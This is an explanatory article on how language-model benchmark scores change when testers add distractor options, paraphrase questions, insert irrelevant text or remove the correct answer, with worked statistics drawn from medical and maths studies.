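CLEAR uses three datasets. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and mostly tests factual knowledge, while MedQA consists of licensing-exam questions that describe individual patients. The third contains real cases from JAMA Clinical Challenges, a feature in the journals of the American Medical Association. Each case gives a complex patient history, asks "What would you do next?" and offers four choices. CLEAR varies the number of distractors from one to three, or from one to four for MedQA.

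Guo and colleagues sampled 1,200 questions from each dataset for 15 open models with one billion to 72 billion parameters, and used 400 of them for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They asked the models to answer both directly and after writing out their reasoning step by step. Including the versions that replaced the right answer with a way to abstain, they collected over 2.6 million responses. GPT-5.2 was the newest model they tested, so the study has no results for the stronger models released since. They don't mention shuffling the options in their description of the method.

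On the JAMA cases with direct answers, average accuracy across the 17 models was 71.1% with one distractor, 59.3% with two and 52.5% with three. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0%, 83.8% and 78.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell less on the exam questions, from 92.2% to 84.0% on MedMCQA with three distractors and from 95.5% to 90.5% on MedQA with four.

Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects. With three distractors, it helped 12 of the 17 models on MedQA and 10 on MedMCQA, but only 7 on the JAMA cases. Gains were typically below five points, while some losses exceeded 30. GPT-5.2 lost 10 points on MedMCQA, 11.5 on MedQA and 13.2 on the JAMA cases. Step-by-step prompting also did not generally reduce the number of points lost with each extra distractor.

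Guo and colleagues suggest that models overthink simple factual questions and that real cases look unlike their training data. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-5.2's large loss on MedQA, where the questions are well structured and most models improved. Ku found the opposite effect on the law school test, where switching off the reasoning that GPT-5 does before it answers lowered its accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5%. This differs somewhat from changing the prompt, because GPT-5 learned to reason this way in training. When Ku asked GPT-5 to follow a set method step by step, accuracy barely changed. CLEAR's result is a reason to test both styles of prompt, but it doesn't show that reasoning is generally bad for medical questions.

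### How much of the fall is guessing

Adding options lowers the score of a model that knows nothing, from 50% with one distractor to 25% with three. Part of the fall in CLEAR is therefore simple arithmetic. To estimate how much, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *c* of the items and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

*A* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (*k* + 1).

Solving for *c* gives chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect record:

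*c* = (*A* − 1/(*k* + 1)) / (1 − 1/(*k* + 1)).

With one distractor, for example, an accuracy of 71.1% becomes (0.711 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.42. The corrected columns below are calculated from Guo and colleagues' published accuracy table and don't appear in their paper.

| Distractors | Random guessing | Average accuracy | Corrected average | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-5.2 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
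| 1 | 50.0% | 71.1% | 0.42 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 59.3% | 0.39 | 83.8% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 0.37 | 78.5% | 0.71 |

If the average model had known a constant 42% of the answers, guessing alone would have lowered its accuracy from 71.1% to about 56.7%, which is more than 14 of the 18.6 points it lost. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.2 guessed less, so guessing explains only 5 of the 11.5 points it lost. Accuracy corrected for guessing therefore fell only slightly on average, but it fell more for GPT-5.2, the best model.

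The correction also affects how to interpret another of the study's findings. Guo and colleagues report that larger models are less affected by extra distractors. They point out that on MedQA, adding a second distractor lowered accuracy by 14 points for Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter version but by only 7 for its 72-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model had more correct guesses to lose. Guessing would account for losses of about 11 and 4 points, leaving about 3 points unexplained for each model. Random guessing would also make the first added distractor reduce accuracy the most, because the chance of guessing correctly falls by 17 points when a second distractor is added but by only 8 when a third is.

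A real model may favour wrong answers or a particular answer position, instead of just knowing some answers and guessing the others. Llama 3.2 1B scored 43.4% on the JAMA cases with one distractor, which is below the 50% expected from guessing and gives a corrected score of −0.13. Knowing some answers and guessing the others would give an expected score of at least 50%.

The formula also ignores partial knowledge. Suppose a model can rule out two of the three distractors on every item but has to guess between the right answer and the third. If the tester draws distractors at random, as in CLEAR, the one it can't rule out is present a third of the time at *k* = 1, two thirds of the time at *k* = 2 and always at *k* = 3. Accuracy is then 83%, 67% and 50%, and the corrected score is 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33. The corrected score falls even though the model can rule out the same distractors throughout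 and the longer list doesn't confuse it.

GPT-5.2's remaining drop may occur because a longer list more often includes the one wrong answer it finds convincing, so the drop doesn't establish that the model gets lost among the options, as Guo and colleagues put it. A tester could separate the two explanations by pairing the right answer with each distractor separately. If the model reliably picks the right answer in all three pairings but fails when the distractors appear together, the length of the list is the likely cause.

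Absurd distractors cause a different problem. If one of the three distractors is a remark about Roger Federer, a guess among the remaining options is right a third of the time, but the formula assumes a quarter. A model that can rule out only that distractor would get a corrected score of 0.11 instead of 0.

### Lists of up to 100 options

Lucky guesses become rare when the list of options is long enough. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences in lists of 4 to 100 options, and ran each sentence at each length 1,000 times, with newly drawn distractors and a new order each time. Three spelling checkers had to agree that each faulty sentence was wrong and that every distractor was right.

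With wrong options from the full range of difficulty, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.8% with four options to 85.7% with 100. HyperCLOVA X Think, a Korean model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 92.6% to 21.2%. After correcting for chance, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.98 to 0.86 and HyperCLOVA X Think's from 0.90 to 0.20, so the four-option test had hidden a large difference between the models. On the 100-option lists, HyperCLOVA X Think also chose one of the first ten sentences far more often than their content justified.

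A long list of options makes the prompt longer, which could itself cause errors. Lee and Son checked this by adding thousands of tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text to the prompts. The stronger models' accuracy changed little, which suggests that the difficulty lay mainly in comparing so many similar sentences. The exception was HyperCLOVA X Think, whose accuracy depended heavily on the content of the added text.

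Even here, a large fall in score doesn't necessarily mean that the model gets worse at judging each sentence. A model that wrongly flags one correct sentence in 100, independently each time, has a 97% chance of making no false alarms among three distractors but only a 37% chance among 99. Long lists therefore separate models that all score near 100% on short ones. But this was a single spelling task with 30 targets, and the falls may be larger or smaller in other subjects.

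Some evidence suggests that the effect varies by task. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared lists of 5 and 11 options. The difference was statistically significant for every model on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, but not for GPT-4o or the Llama models on maths problems from GSM8K. One plausible reason is that a model can solve a maths problem before considering the options, whereas other questions require it to compare them.

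### Lists and real decisions

Some real tasks involve picking from a long list, such as assigning a billing code to a hospital visit or choosing which of 50 software tools to call. A test with many similar options approximates these tasks reasonably well, especially if it uses the actual codes or tools.

Adding wrong options makes the right answer harder to recognize, but the model still doesn't have to recall it, and the list is still guaranteed to contain it. A patient describing symptoms doesn't supply a list of diagnoses, so the model has to think of the possibilities itself. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more direct test of this for medical questions, in which the model sees no options and a second model judges whether its free-text answer matches the answer key.

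Accuracy scores also count all wrong options the same. For the 20 kg child, 30 mg would probably do nothing, while 3,000 mg is ten times the right dose. Testers should therefore record which wrong option a model chose. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) found that doing so roughly doubled the statistical information each item gave about a model's ability. If a model's errors were mostly tenfold overdoses, that would matter more than a few points of accuracy to anyone deciding whether to rely on it for doses.

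## Adding irrelevant or altered text to the question

A tester can also leave the answer options alone and change the text before them. Users misspell words, mention facts that don't matter and paste in documents that don't help. A reliable model should ignore this noise only if it doesn't change the right answer, and the tester has to check that for each item.

### Kinds of noise

The dosing item, in which a child weighs 20 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kg, can be altered in several ways.

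| Kind of noise | Altered text | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Patients need 15 mg of a medicine for every kg they weigh. What dose does a 20 kg child need?" | Still 300 mg |
| Spelling error | "A chlid wieghs 20 kg." | Still 300 mg |
| Transcription error | "15 mg per kg" becomes "50 mg per kg" | 1,000 mg |
| Irrelevant number | "The child's brother weighs 32 kg." | Still 300 mg |
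| Unhelpful document | A leaflet about a different medicine, with a dose of 10 mg per kg | Still 300 mg |
| Contradictory passage | "Today's clinic notes give the child's weight as 25 kg." | Point out the conflict, or give both 300 mg and 375 mg |

A misspelled word is harmless if readers can still recognise it, but an error in a number usually isn't. For example, speech recognition software can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". A model that is given only "fifty" should base its answer on that number, so the tester has to change the answer key too.

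Unhelpful documents are common in prompts because many products search a collection of texts and add the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A leaflet about another medicine doesn't affect the answer, but one that gives a different dose for the same medicine does, because it contradicts the question.

The right response to a contradiction depends on whether the item gives a reason to trust one source over the other. If the clinic notes listed 17 kg but were a year old, today's weight would be the right one to use, and the answer would still be 300 mg.

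### Comparing original and altered items

The altered text can come from a template, a script or a language model. Someone then checks that the right answer hasn't changed, and the model answers the original and altered versions of every question under the same settings, with the options in the same order. The tester compares the paired results for each question as well as the totals.

It is worth reporting the average change in accuracy, the worst case (the share of items the model gets right in every version) and the flip rate (the share that switch between right and wrong in either direction). Suppose a model answers 100 items before and after a paraphrase:

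| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% on both versions of the questions, so the average change is zero. But 24% of the items flip between right and wrong, and the model gets only 68% right in both versions. In general, if *b* of *n* items go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the average change is (*c* − *b*)/*n* and the flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/*n*.

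Some flips would happen even if the tester ran the original prompt twice, so the tester needs to measure that rate as a baseline. The flip rate also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which the tester can find only by comparing the answers themselves.

The worst-case score falls as the number of versions of a question grows, just as the count of tasks passed on every run falls with more runs. A model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independent of the others, would get all six versions right only 74% of the time, so a worst-case score means little unless the tester also reports the number of versions.

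### Paraphrased benchmarks

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the paraphrase studies, covering 34 models and almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. The models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, answered with an option number and no reasoning.

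Across the original wording and five paraphrases of each question, a model changed its answer on an average of 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The published scores for the original wording average about 59% across the six benchmarks, compared with 54% for both the first and the fifth paraphrase, though these figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

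The models' ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The original wording therefore seems adequate for deciding which of two models is better, but scores on it probably overstate how well either would do on differently worded questions.

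Some of the most consistent models were among the least accurate. Four had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, presumably because they always chose the same option number. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the correlation was −0.51.

The study's weak point is its evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Lunardi and colleagues point out that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, but the number of distinct answers couldn't have fallen, since an extra paraphrase never removes an earlier answer. A paraphrase that changed the meaning would also have raised the number. They plan to check the paraphrases manually in future work.

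Their instructions to GPT-4o mini could also have caused problems. They told it to complete any sentence fragment naturally, but in the HellaSwag benchmark, the tested model has to choose the best continuation of a short text. If the text stops mid-sentence, completing it may give away the answer or conflict with it. The 15–30% figure therefore reflects both unstable models and, to an unknown extent, faulty paraphrases.

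### Accuracy and consistency on medical questions

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, EACL 2026) tests 11 models on seven versions of about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and reports accuracy and consistency separately. One version is the standard question. The other six move the correct option to the last position, remove the option labels, replace the option letters with Roman numerals, ask for the three wrong options, replace the correct option with "None of the provided options", or remove the options altogether.

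One measure, ReAcc, is the share of questions a model gets right in all seven versions. The other, ReCon, is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
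| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b are nearly tied on average accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b answered all seven versions correctly for 8.5% more of the questions. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, is more accurate than Gemma but less consistent. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training doesn't make models more robust. That was true of two of the three medical models they tested, but the third, Llama3-Med42-8B, improved in both accuracy and consistency.

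One version of the questions accounts for much of the gap between accuracy and ReAcc. GPT-5-mini got only 64.1% of the questions right when "None of the provided options" replaced the right answer, so its ReAcc couldn't have been higher than 64.1% even if it had answered every other version correctly. Recognising that the answer is missing is also a different skill from ignoring a change of format. None of the seven versions paraphrases the patient's description or adds noise to it, so the study tests how models handle changes in question format more than how they handle messy medical notes.

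*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness because it mostly follows from accuracy. The team ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that included paraphrases, random strings and tabs in place of spaces. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. On IMDB, an easy test of whether film reviews are positive, accuracy was 95–97% and models gave the same answer every time on 81–94% of the examples. If their errors had fallen at random, they would have done so on only 33–54%.

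This is good evidence that models are more consistent on tasks they have mastered. But the datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, and over that range almost any measure of competence would correlate with accuracy. It is less clear that accuracy can replace a robustness test when choosing between two similar models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the examples and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

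Tabs and random strings had little effect on average accuracy in these tests. They only roughly approximate typing mistakes, and these results don't show how errors in names or doses would affect accuracy.

### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Much of the research on irrelevant text began with school maths, where it is easy to prove that a sentence doesn't matter. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence says that 20 years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

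The study started with 100 problems and used many altered versions of each. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the originals when it reasoned step by step, and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered versions. It solved every version of only 6% of the problems. With about 40 versions per problem, though, a model that solved each version 95% of the time would solve every version of only about 13% of the problems if its errors were independent.

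The 95% starting accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. On a broader set of GSM8K problems, the same prompt scored about 60%. The model probably solved some of the chosen problems by luck, and any edit could have made it fail them. Comparing different kinds of added sentence avoids this bias. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it wasn't. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

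*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added text that looked more relevant to the question. In one problem from its GSM-NoOp dataset, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on similar problems without the extra clause to 63.1% with it, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

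A longer prompt or an extra number might have caused part of the fall. Qu and Gomes (2026) tested this in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* by rebuilding the unreleased dataset and adding two controls. One inserts harmless text without digits, and the other puts the number from the tempting clause into a harmless description.

| Text added to the problem | Accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B |
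|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Harmless text without digits | 94.1% |
| Harmless text with a number | 89.8% |
| Tempting clause with the same number | 78.0% |

The extra text lowered the score by about one point, and the presence of a number lowered it by about four more. The remaining 12 points of the drop came from the clause's apparent relevance. Without the controls, a tester might have attributed the whole 17-point drop to any one of these.

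Qu and Gomes also traced the failures to a set of attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text. These heads appear to help the model decide which operations to perform, and strengthening some of them corrected about half of the failures. This weakens the claim that the model doesn't reason at all, since one faulty step in an otherwise working process would produce the same wrong answers.

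### Reasoning models under distraction

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) found that newer reasoning models stayed highly accurate on the original GSM-IC problems even when they reasoned at length. The paper also introduced a much simpler test. The prompt contains the sentence "You have an apple and an orange", up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and a question about how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less.

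With five distractors in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but that comparison ranked several answers to the same question by length. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the extra length needn't have caused the errors. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1 showed no such fall.

Distractors still lower scores in other tests on maths problems. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that they lowered reasoning models' scores by 14–20 points, and that these models used about five times as many tokens as standard ones. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the problem. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), errors rose with the number of distractors, and rose faster on problems that needed more steps.

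Text that is obviously unrelated to the question can also lower accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each question. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% with and without the extract, while Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 81.6% to 78.0% and gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. The extract also made gpt-oss-120b's reasoning about two thirds shorter.

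In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, models dismissed the plays in about a line and showed no sign of confusion. Their reasoning was shorter mostly because they checked their first answer less. To test whether the extra text was responsible, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model continue. It finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 added tokens. Irrelevant text can therefore lead a model to reason too little, as well as to reason at length about the wrong things.

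Retrieved documents can lower accuracy more than plainly unrelated text, such as Shakespeare, because they resemble useful evidence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories or "hard negatives" to 11 datasets. A hard negative is a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant to the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with random documents and by 38% with hard negatives. The largest fall for any model was 81%.

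Those percentages depend on the choice of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can greatly lower. The model with the 81% fall, a small version of DeepSeek R1, scored 0.8% on one customer-service dataset. An ordinary average of the same published scores gives a fall of about 45% for that model, and 29% instead of 38% for Gemini. The results for individual datasets are more informative. With hard negatives, Gemini's score fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition maths.

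The researchers filtered out distractors that helped the model. A passage containing a plausible false fact could still pass that filter, and the item would then contain a contradiction. Some of the drop in performance on document questions may therefore come from items without a clear right answer.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, gave models that read both images and text a caption that the image showed to be wrong, such as one naming the wrong side of an object as facing the camera. Accuracy fell substantially, though less for commercial models than for open ones. It fell less when "but I could be wrong" was added to the caption. Adding an "I'm not sure" option didn't help the open models and tended to lower their accuracy further. These results concern images, and a model might treat two conflicting written records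 differently.

None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026. Models of similar age differ widely, so a good result for one is weak evidence about another.

### When an alteration changes the question

Critics can rightly object that some alterations change the correct answer or produce text that no user would write. In the GSM-IC problem about Jessica, the added sentence describes a time before Claire was born and implies that her father was 14 at her birth. The answer is still 24, but a careful reader might reasonably wonder whether the problem contains a mistake.

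One GSM-NoOp problem is harder to defend. The task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but people don't usually attach a condition to a question unless it matters, so it is understandable that both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items. Subtracting the small kiwis in the kiwi problem can't be explained this way, because they still count toward the total.

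Human checking is the best answer to the first part of the objection. Reviewers can solve the altered question without seeing the answer key, and the tester keeps it only if they reach the original answer. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences they added were acceptable English and did not change the solutions. Qu and Gomes had a language model propose three clauses for each type of problem, chose one by hand, and checked a random sample of the finished questions.

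Checking a small sample of paraphrases isn't enough for the strictest measures. If reviewers check 100 paraphrases and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be around 3%. With five paraphrases per item, a 3% rate would leave about 14% of items with at least one faulty version. That is close to the low end of the paraphrase study's results, in which models changed their answers on 15–30% of questions. Testers who report worst cases or flips should therefore have people check every item that flipped, plus a random sample of those that didn't, so that they don't examine only the model's failures.

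Reviewers can separately judge whether a user could plausibly write the altered text. An unrealistic item can still help show what distracts a model, as the apple and orange test did, but its error rate doesn't predict errors in ordinary use. To predict those, it is better to take the noise from real messages, notes and search results. People should also answer a sample of these items, because a fall in a model's score doesn't by itself mean that people would have done better. Psychology research that Shi and colleagues cite found that irrelevant information also lowers some children's and adults' accuracy on word problems.

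## Removing the correct answer from the options

A tester can delete the correct answer, so that the model has to reject every option on the list. People create the same situation when they ask a chatbot whether a rash is eczema or psoriasis and it is neither. Longer lists, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences leave the correct answer in place.

### How the substitution works

Testers usually replace the correct option in a multiple-choice item with "None of the above", which becomes the new correct answer. The dosing item without its 300 mg option was an example. Someone then checks that every other option is wrong, and the tester compares the model's responses to the original and altered items.

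The method takes little work, since it needs no new questions and a script can still do the grading. The option "None of the other answers" can go anywhere in the list, whereas "None of the above" makes sense only at the end, where a model that favours the last position would get undeserved credit.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, used the second wording to separate reasoning from memory. They argue that a model can't reach the new answer by recalling words that usually go with the question. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models lost 50% of their accuracy on average on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, compared with 57% on MMLU. The larger loss on MMLU is consistent with models having memorised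 some public questions, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

### Checking that no right answer remains

Sánchez Salido and colleagues set aside about 5% of MMLU's questions as unsuitable. For the rest, they treated the options left after removing the correct answer as wrong "by design". That holds if the exam writer intended exactly one option to be right. But many questions ask for the best option, and when that option is deleted, the second best becomes the best available answer.

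For example, one MMLU question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is a fetus. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that when that option is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice because it is the previous stage.

Many medical questions, such as which treatment to try first, have more than one defensible answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam set, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question, and only 68 were kept in the validated set. Suppose nobody had checked, and each of the other 32 had a second defensible answer. A perfect model would have chosen those answers and scored 68%, and the tester would have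 reported a 32-point drop even though the model made no mistakes.

Removing the keyed answer from a maths question is less likely to leave another correct option, but it still can. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right option from 1,237 maths questions in MMLU-Pro, which have ten options each. One question asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The keyed answer is 1:4, but 15:60 is also an option. Kim and Jung had two chatbots screen every question, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand and removed 47 with wrong keys and 72 with another possible answer.

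GPT-5 chose one of the remaining options on 17.5% of all the questions, but on only 11.6% of those that passed the check. Roughly 40% of its apparent errors therefore came from the 119 faulty questions, which were about a tenth of the total.

| Study | Questions | Share judged unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | MMLU | About 5% |
| Kim and Jung | 400 questions from MMLU | 15% |
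| Tam and colleagues | MMLU | 27% in science and maths subjects, 50% in social sciences |
| Kim and Jung | Maths questions from MMLU-Pro | 10% |
| Bedi and colleagues | 100 questions from MedQA | 32% |

The first three rows concern the same benchmark, so the share depends heavily on who judges and by what rules. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o apply written rules and compared its labels with human labels on 200 questions. They report 72.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.82. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and so can't exceed the raw agreement.

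### How far accuracy falls

On the 68 validated questions, every model that Bedi and colleagues tested did worse after the substitution. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, a drop of 8.8 percentage points. o3-mini, the other reasoning model, dropped by 16.2 points, and Llama 3.3 70B by 38.2, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each dropped by between 26 and 37 points. Their exact drops are unclear because the results table lists them as 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 points, in that order, while in the text the same figures are matched to the models differently.

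The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The endpoints of all the published intervals are multiples of 1/74, which suggests that the calculation used 74 questions instead of 68.

Newer models do better, at least in maths. Kim and Jung told models to answer "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct. They looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original version, since failures on these were probably not due to a lack of knowledge. On these questions, GPT-5 abstained 89.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 90.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 80.6%. GPT-5-mini abstained 87.2% of the time in maths but only 57.8% on questions from a mixture of MMLU subjects.

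The study also tested a prompt that told Gemini 3 Flash to abstain if unsure but didn't mention that every choice might be wrong. With this prompt, the model's failure rate on questions it could solve was 32.5% instead of 9.1%.

Some questions in the medical test set MetaMedQA also lack a correct option, and others can't be answered at all. Griot and colleagues used the set to argue in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models aren't aware enough of what they know for medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) ran two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions and asked for an answer, a confidence figure and a judgement of whether more information was needed.

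| Model | Overall accuracy | Missing answers recognised | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

When the correct answer was removed, GPT-5.5 recognised this about two-thirds of the time, more than three times as often as the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models simply lack this ability.

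### Why models choose a wrong option

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a medical question should do equally well after the substitution, so a drop suggests that it matches patterns instead. But scores could also drop if models compare the options and pick the most plausible one, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes. Such a model could have extensive medical knowledge and reason well about which option is better, but never check whether the option it picks is correct. If the right answer were removed, it would confidently choose the next most plausible option.

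Differences between subjects support this explanation. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models and found that accuracy fell by 30–50% overall, with a drop over three times as large in business ethics as in college maths. They suggest that a model solves a maths problem first and then looks for its answer among the options, but has to compare the options to answer an ethics question.

How often models choose "none of the above" also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave models lists with no correct choice and a "none of the above" option. When the wrong options came at random from other questions, the models chose "none of the above" 93–100% of the time. With the question's own wrong options, the rate was 79–88% on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and only 7–37% on a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A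 test with implausible wrong options would therefore make models look much better at recognizing a missing answer than they are.

### Leaving out "None of the above"

Some tests remove the right answer and put nothing in its place. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models two wrong options and told them to respond only with A or B. The questions were simple sums, plus 400 questions from MMLU and 200 from the medical set MedMCQA. A model got credit for either pointing out that both options were wrong or giving the correct answer anyway.

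The prompt had three versions. One warned that the answer might not be among the options, one gave no hint, and one told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong. A control version offered one right and one wrong option to confirm that the model could do the sums.

| Model | Control | With a warning | No hint | Told to choose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
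| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

These results are for the sums, so ignorance can't explain the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught almost every missing answer when given a one-sentence warning, but almost none without it. Its low score without the warning therefore reflects how it handled the instruction to reply with a single letter, and is weak evidence about whether it could detect the problem.

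That is a weakness in a test of judgement, because a model that replies "A" is obeying the user and can earn credit only by disobeying. The scores also depend on the exact wording. Averaged over six similar prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored 80.2% without a hint instead of 42.5%. Still, users do ask badly framed questions and demand one-word answers, and a model that chooses between two wrong doses because the prompt asked for a letter could do harm. The study is best read as a measure of how far a model will follow a faulty instruction.

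Góral and colleagues also compared models before and after training to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Without a hint, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 99% before this training and 16% after it. They take this as a sign that training for helpfulness can impair judgement, and Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for CLEAR's results. The evidence is mixed, however, because DeepSeekMath-7B scored 92% at first and 12% after training on instructions, but 100% after further training on preferences. A model without this training may also score well partly because it completes the sum instead of giving the single letter requested.

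### The humility deficit

CLEAR replaced the right answer with "None of the above" while varying the number of distractors, *k*. Guo and colleagues define the humility deficit as

*H* = accuracy when the right option is present − abstention rate when it is absent.

On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose the correct answer 78.5% of the time when it was among the options. When the correct answer was removed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" 50.7% of the time, which is 27.8 points lower. GPT-4o's figures were 69.2% and 29.8%, a drop of 39.4 points. The average abstention rate across all the models was 26.0%, about what random guessing would give. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised that rate by only 2.4 points.

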